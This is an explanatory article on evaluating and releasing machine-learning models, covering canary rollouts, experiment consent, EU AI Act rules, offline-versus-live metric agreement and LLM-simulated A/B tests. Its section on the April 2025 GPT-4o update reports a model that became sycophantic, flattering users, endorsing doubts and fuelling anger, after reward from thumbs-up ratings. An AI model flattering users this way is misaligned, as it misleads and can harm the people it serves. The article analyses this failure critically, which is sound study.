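The share grows as evidence accumulates, without anyone choosing the stages. The limit holds with high probability, and only for the measure the team has chosen. If a chatbot solved more complaints but gave a few people dangerous advice, the algorithm would still send it more customers. The method works best when results arrive quickly. If the airline has to wait 14 days to learn whether a complaint is really solved, it must treat recent conversations as possible failures until then.

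### Is it always safer to keep the old model?

Rollback helps only if the old model still works, which it may not if the world has changed since the team trained it, a problem known as drift. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a system that responds to drift in three ways. It retrains the model if there is enough labelled data and accuracy has clearly fallen, alerts staff if the evidence is incomplete, and rolls back if a retrained model does badly.

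Every retrained model must pass a two-stage canary test. It first receives 20% of the inputs until 300 of them have labels, then all inputs until 600 have labels. The system rolls back to the old model if the new one is less accurate by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted. After a rollback for corrupted data, the system blocks retraining until the data look clean or a time limit runs out.

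The researchers compared this system with simpler policies on 13 streams of real data, including records of flights, weather and electricity. Eight streams were unaltered, and the other five had artificial changes added. They scored each policy by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

The full system did not do best overall, although the researchers had predicted it would. When retraining was penalised only as much as one wrong prediction, removing the canary and rollback improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams and lowered it on one. Adding a canary to a policy that retrained whenever it detected drift lowered the score on 11 streams and raised it on one. The canaries rejected many new models that would have been better than the outdated ones.

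The system made far fewer correct predictions than simple retraining even on a stream with subtly corrupted data, the case rollback was designed for, although it rolled back in 22 of 30 runs after the corruption began. The full system beat all three simpler policies on only four streams, and only when one retraining was counted as equivalent to dozens or hundreds of wrong predictions.

These results count against automatic rollback when conditions are changing fast, but they do not show that canaries are useless for a chatbot. The canary was simulated, and all the data were tables with one right answer per case. Every error counted equally, so preventing a rare disaster earned no extra credit, although that is a main reason for using a canary. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that the range of retraining costs they first chose was too low.

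The system also checked the new model's accuracy repeatedly without correcting for the repeated checks, which the researchers say causes more mistaken rollbacks. A sequential test could have rejected fewer good models. The airline should also check before each release that its old chatbot is a safe fallback. If the refund rules have changed since the last release, the old chatbot could give customers wrong answers.

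### Consent and the Facebook experiment

A canary limits how many people a bad model can affect, but it doesn't determine whether a company may experiment on them. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, hiding some emotionally positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote.

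Facebook did not tell these users about the experiment or ask their permission. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting the company's data policy. Critics replied that informed consent requires people to know what a study involves and be free to refuse. They also objected that Facebook had deliberately tried to change people's moods without safeguards for those who might be depressed. The average effect was small, but it could include a larger effect on a few vulnerable people. The journal later published a statement of concern about the lack of informed consent and of a chance to opt out. It also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules that protect people in federally funded research.

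Defenders of such experiments point out that companies change their products all the time without asking anyone. A company that gives an untested change to everyone exposes more people to it than an experiment would, and learns less about its effects. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer, Heck and colleagues found that people often thought it less appropriate to compare two policies in a randomised experiment than to impose either one on everyone (*Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, 2019). This was true even when participants had no objection to either policy and nobody knew which was better.

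The argument is convincing when a company could reasonably give either version to everyone, because random assignment then adds no risk and helps the company find out which version is worse. But the argument does not justify testing a version that the company expects to harm people, or one with risks that users would not expect from an ordinary update. The airline could reasonably compare two polite, well-tested chatbots after telling customers that it runs such trials. Before testing whether a chatbot can safely advise passengers with medical conditions, it should ask for their consent.

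### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "testing in real-world conditions", meaning temporary trials of an AI system outside a laboratory before it goes on the market. Article 60 covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. The developer must get the national authority's approval for a testing plan. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to another six.

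Participants must give informed consent before taking part, except in some law-enforcement tests. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The developer must also report serious incidents and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test.

These rules would probably not apply to the airline's experiment, because a complaints chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. They also do not cover routine A/B tests of products already on the market, although data-protection and consumer law still apply.

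Article 60, like the Act's duties on subgroup results, was due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission has proposed postponing such duties and extending real-world testing to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, so a company planning a test should check which version of the rules is in force.

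## Where offline tests and live results disagree

Live experiments are slow and expose real people to untested models, so most teams use offline results to choose which models to test live. This works only if offline results predict live ones. Several companies have run both kinds of test on the same models and published how well the results matched.

### 150 models at Booking.com

By 2019 the travel website Booking.com had put about 150 machine-learning models in front of customers. It judged each model by a randomised experiment on business measures such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who book. *150 successful machine learning models* (acolyer, 2019) summarises a paper on what the company learned, by its employees Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez.

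Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between offline gains and business gains across 23 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a model that had already proved its value in an experiment and a possible replacement. Most of the replacements did better offline. The researchers measured offline gains with AUC for classification models and mean reciprocal rank for ranking models. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of scores that are 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on.

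With only 23 points, a measured correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.49 to +0.33. The data rule out a strong positive relationship but not a modest one. They also cover only a narrow range of quality, because every old model was a success and a team would rarely run an experiment on a replacement that looked much worse. An offline test could be useless for choosing between two good models and still reliably reject a broken one. The paper calls offline performance "just a health check" (quoted in Motohashi, 2019, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*).

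Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations. One is that a product may have no more value to gain, however accurate its model becomes.

Another reason offline gains can fail to show up in live results is that successive models increasingly agree, so the new one affects few visitors. In an example from Motohashi, the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of its mistakes but makes new ones in another 5% of cases. Accuracy rises to 85%, but at most 15% of visitors get a different prediction, so an experiment has little difference to detect.

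The third explanation is that the model has become too good at improving a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was looking at. Visitors clicked on the recommendations, presumably to compare the hotels, but the number of choices overwhelmed them and fewer people booked. Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes the same pattern at the company, where a team can raise a proxy by 20% and later find that the long-term measure has barely moved.

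Finally, people may dislike a prediction because it is accurate. PhocusWire reports an experiment in which Booking.com predicted which room a business traveller would choose. One group saw the usual site and another saw the predicted room. For a third group, the site calculated the prediction but did not show it, so the team could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the delay caused by calculating it. Within a day it was clear that people hated the recommendation, more than anything in the 250 other experiments that the person in charge had run there. The team checked whether the model was choosing the wrong rooms and found that it was right 75% of the time.

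If a more accurate model takes longer to run, the delay can also cancel out its offline gain. When Booking.com deliberately made its pages about 30% slower, its conversion rate fell by about 0.5%.

The company kept using machine learning and had more than 480 models in use by 2024, according to InfoQ (2026). It often gained more by changing what a model predicted, or the data it used, than by making the same prediction more accurate. For example, it replaced a model that inferred preferences from clicks with one that used the text of guests' reviews.

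### When offline metrics predict well

A study at Amazon found much closer agreement between offline and live results. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of models that rank search results. They used interleaving to find which model in each pair led customers to buy more products, then checked whether each of 36 offline metrics ranked the same model higher. The offline tests used about two million recent searches and the purchases that followed.

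Many of the metrics were versions of NDCG, which gives more credit for putting relevant products near the top:

DCG = relevance₁ / log₂(2) + relevance₂ / log₂(3) + relevance₃ / log₂(4) + …

NDCG = DCG / highest possible DCG

If a customer bought one product, a model that ranked it first scores 1, and a model that ranked it third scores 1/log₂(4), or 0.5.

The best metrics correctly predicted the live winner in 94% of all pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference. These metrics counted a product as relevant if the customer had bought it. When the researchers instead used an estimate of how likely customers were to buy each product, agreement fell to between 62% and 78%, even though they had designed this estimate to correct for each product's position on the page.

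The less accurate metrics were at least as good at detecting statistically significant differences between models. With the estimated probabilities, NDCG over the top ten products found a significant difference in more than 99% of all model pairs. A team could therefore get a highly significant offline result from a metric that ranks the wrong model higher more than a fifth of the time. The result would show that the models differ on the metric, but only a live test could show whether customers care about the difference.

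Several differences likely explain why Amazon's results look so much better than Booking.com's. Amazon's best offline metrics and its live metric both counted purchases, whereas Booking.com compared general measures of accuracy with business results. Amazon also tested only whether the offline metrics picked the better model, while Booking.com's correlation depends on the size of each gain as well. Finally, Amazon's purchase records depend on what customers were shown, so they are probably best for evaluating models that rank products much as the live one did. A very different model might promote good products that few customers had had the chance to buy.

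Offline and live results can agree more closely at one stage of a system than at another. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) studied an advertising system that first gathers possible ads and then narrows them down. Offline metrics generally correlated better with revenue at the narrowing stage than at the gathering stage, where several methods contribute ads. Improving one of those methods may change little if the others supply most of the ads that people see.

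Studies of recommendation systems have often found that offline and live results disagree. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reviews studies that compared algorithms both offline and with people. In most of them, the algorithm that was most accurate offline was neither the most successful online nor the one that people thought most accurate. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the weak correlation between offline and online results as a major open question. For chatbots, OpenAI's deployment simulation predicted the direction of most large changes in harmful content, but this doesn't show that offline tests can predict how well a model helps its users.

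A company can repeat Amazon's check on its own past experiments. Suppose the hypothetical airline has run 40 experiments with a clear winner, and its offline score picked that winner in 30 of them. That is 75% agreement, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 60% to 86%. The score is better than a coin toss, but the airline should not release a chatbot based on the score alone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

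Offline and live results can also agree and both be misleading. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users too readily. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's pre-release checks and their results.

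| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No warning of sycophancy |
| "Vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some felt that it was slightly off |
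| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but these were not part of the release process. OpenAI also had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about changes in tone and style. It had to weigh favourable numbers against the testers' vague unease, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

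The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began returning to the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week.

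OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. The update included newer data, changes to memory, and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding thumbs-up ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

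In November 2025, a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries gave more details of the A/B test. According to the version syndicated in Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI had narrowed many possible updates to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. The Decoder reports that managers approved the release anyway to prioritise engagement, and that the version OpenAI restored afterwards also had problems with sycophancy.

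### Bad metrics and a bad decision

The metrics failed because they measured approval. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the A/B test. If the model had learned to get them by flattering users, the test would have recorded flattery as an improvement. A larger test would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

Daily return visits had the same weakness. Repeat visits are a good guide to how well a search engine works, but people may return to a chatbot because it tells them what they want to hear. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing models by A/B test can favour models that keep people using the product over models that help them. It adds that OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, in September 2025.

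A behavioural test could have measured sycophancy directly. For example, a tester can ask the model to assess the same weak business plan twice, presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. The model may phrase its answer more gently when the plan is the user's, but its verdict should be the same. A test like this would also have made a useful guardrail metric.

OpenAI's decision to release the model was a separate failure. Testers whose job was to notice problems the metrics did not capture had already warned the company, and the favourable results did not contradict their warning because no metric covered the behaviour that worried them. Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over these testers. OpenAI itself calls the release "the wrong call".

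The testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was. They had not identified sycophancy, and OpenAI has not published how often similar unease turned out to be unfounded. A company that blocked every update that seemed odd to someone might release very little. But instead of releasing or rejecting the update, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, turned those into tests and kept the update limited to a small share of users for another week or two.

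OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks.
- Problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, could block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who had agreed to give feedback.
- Spot checks by staff would count for more in the final decision.
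- OpenAI would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

These changes address both the metrics and the release decision. The most important is probably the right to block a release on qualitative evidence, because new tests for sycophancy would not catch other faults that nobody has thought to measure.

The problem continued after the update. OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of them protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on teaching ChatGPT to contradict users when it had good reason.

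### Language models in place of users

If language models could play the users in an experiment, no real user would have to try a bad chatbot. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines when this would give the right answer. The tester describes a person to a language model, shows it the old or the new version of a product and records its response. With enough responses, this measures the effect on the language model very precisely, but the effect on people may be different.

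The researchers treat the model's response as a surrogate, an idea from medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure because heart attacks take years to appear. They show that surrogate responses can reveal the average effect on people under two conditions:

- **Surrogacy:** the model's response captures everything about the change that affects people. For two people with the same background and the same model response, knowing which version each saw would not help to predict what they do.
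- **Comparability:** the relationship between the model's responses and people's behaviour is the same in the new experiment as in the past experiments used to learn it.

Suppose the airline uses a language model to predict, from conversations with its old and new chatbots, whether each customer will reopen the complaint. If the new chatbot takes a minute to reply, the delay may annoy customers without affecting the language model's predictions, so surrogacy fails. If the airline learned how the predictions relate to customers' behaviour from small changes of wording, and then tests a chatbot that can pay refunds, comparability may fail.

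The model's predictions do not have to be accurate in themselves, because the tester can calibrate them against past experiments on people:

calibrated prediction = average human outcome in past cases with the same background and the same model response

estimated effect = average calibrated prediction for the new version − average for the old version

If the language model predicts that 10% of customers will reopen a complaint when 5% do, and 20% when 10% do, calibration removes the error by halving its predictions.

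Language models also answer partly at random, which makes effects look smaller than they are. With a linear calibration, the estimate shrinks by this factor, where K is the number of responses averaged for each case:

share of the effect recovered = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / K)

If the signal and the noise have equal variance, using one response per case recovers half of the effect, and averaging ten responses recovers 91%.

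Persson and colleagues tested the method on data from Upworthy, a website that ran 32,487 experiments on its headlines between 2013 and 2015. They selected 417 experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and the researchers averaged its answers. The table shows the estimated effect of using a question.

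| Source of the estimate | Change in click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model's raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The raw predictions were in the right direction but much too small. The last two rows use flexible machine-learning methods to calibrate them. The results are too imprecise to show that these methods close the gap. The researchers say they do, because the remaining difference from the human effect is not statistically significant. But for the random forest, that difference is 0.037 points with a margin of error of about 0.06, so the method could be exactly right or missing more than three-quarters of the effect.

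Headlines are also an unusually favourable case. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out that the changes were all short pieces of similar text, the outcome was a simple click, and language models have read a great deal about what makes headlines attractive. The researchers could also calibrate the model on hundreds of past experiments of the same type, while most companies have a mixture of experiments on different parts of a product. To check whether the model had memorised the headlines, the researchers gave it the first few words of 300 of them, and it could not complete them.

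A team can check the two conditions on past experiments but cannot prove that they hold for a new kind of change, so the method is least reliable for changes unlike those the team has already tested. Long-term results are even harder to predict, because the language model's response has to predict people's current behaviour, which has to predict their later behaviour.

Persson and colleagues suggest combining the language model's estimate with a small experiment on people. The size of that experiment should minimise:

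expected loss = people in the small experiment × cost per person + all users × loss per user from a wrong decision × chance of a wrong decision

A larger experiment on people is worthwhile when a wrong decision would be expensive or the change is unlike anything the company has tested.

### Can anyone predict the winner?

Some companies sell language models as a way to predict which version of a web page will win an A/B test. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested such a system for the software company Squoosh. Given screenshots from 330 real experiments, Gemini 3 Flash predicted the winner of each.

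Raw accuracy would have been misleading, because the new version had won about 76% of the experiments. A program that always chose the new version would therefore score 76% without looking at the pages. Dooskin used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored 0.141, and 0.108 on the experiments with a statistically significant winner, where the interval included zero. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better.

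The model's predictions seemed better on the half of the experiments where its repeated votes mostly agreed. Kappa there was 0.311 for significant results, though the interval ran from 0.025 to 0.555 and Dooskin had tried several cut-offs. A follow-up on new experiments counted only unanimous votes and gave a kappa of −0.1 on just 33 predictions. Of these, 31 could be compared with an earlier run, and the model had made the same choice in all of them. A language model can therefore give the same answer every time and still be unable to predict what people will do.

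Professional experimenters are not much better at predicting results. Dooskin cites a contest in which more than 200 professionals predicted the results of eight real experiments. They got 2.3 right on average, which was no better than chance. Squoosh also asked 15 experts for predictions, which often agreed with one another (kappa 0.53) but agreed with the real results only about as often as chance (kappa about 0). Dooskin suggests that experts and language models share popular beliefs about what makes a good web page.

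Unlike in the contest, the experts in the GPT-4o case were right and the data were misleading. The two groups had different tasks. The professionals in the contest had to predict what other people would click on, which an experiment measures well. OpenAI's testers were judging whether the model behaved as the company intended, which its experiment did not measure. Expert opinion is therefore a poor substitute for an A/B test, but it does justify investigating a problem that the test could not have detected.

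### Offline tests as a filter

Spotify recommends running offline tests before online experiments, but not as a replacement for them. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether a change does what its designers intended, from validation, which checks whether that benefits users. A language-model grader can verify that a new recommender makes fewer unsuitable suggestions, but only an experiment can show whether people who receive better suggestions are more likely to keep using the service.

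The benefit depends on how accurate the filter is. Suppose the airline has 100 ideas for improving its chatbot, and 12 of them would help customers. The table is based on the assumption that an experiment always detects a good idea.

| Filter | Experiments to run | Good ideas found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Passes 90% of good ideas and 40% of the others | 46 | 11 | 23% |
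| Passes 60% of good ideas and 40% of the others | 42 | 7 | 17% |

The better filter more than halves the number of experiments and loses only one good idea. The weaker filter also raises the success rate, so it might appear to work well, but it discards five of the 12 good ideas. Spotify illustrates how a filter could discard good ideas with the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, when the software company Qodo saw no improvement in its own coding tests although the model had become much better at longer tasks.

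If the airline runs experiments only on ideas that pass the filter, it will never find out which good ones it has rejected. To check, it could occasionally test a rejected idea that is safe to show to customers. Spotify also recommends running the graders on the output from each experiment and checking whether the version that scored higher was better for users. When the scores and the experiment's results disagree, the team can correct the graders before using them to choose the next candidates.

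Such a filter would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which passed both the offline tests and the experiment. Spotify's rolled-back experiments show the opposite failure. The company withdrew them because of shorter sessions, extra crashes and other declines that no offline evaluation had flagged. The airline therefore needs guardrails in its experiments for harms that offline tests miss, and staff who read conversations and are authorised to delay a release even when both sets of results look good.
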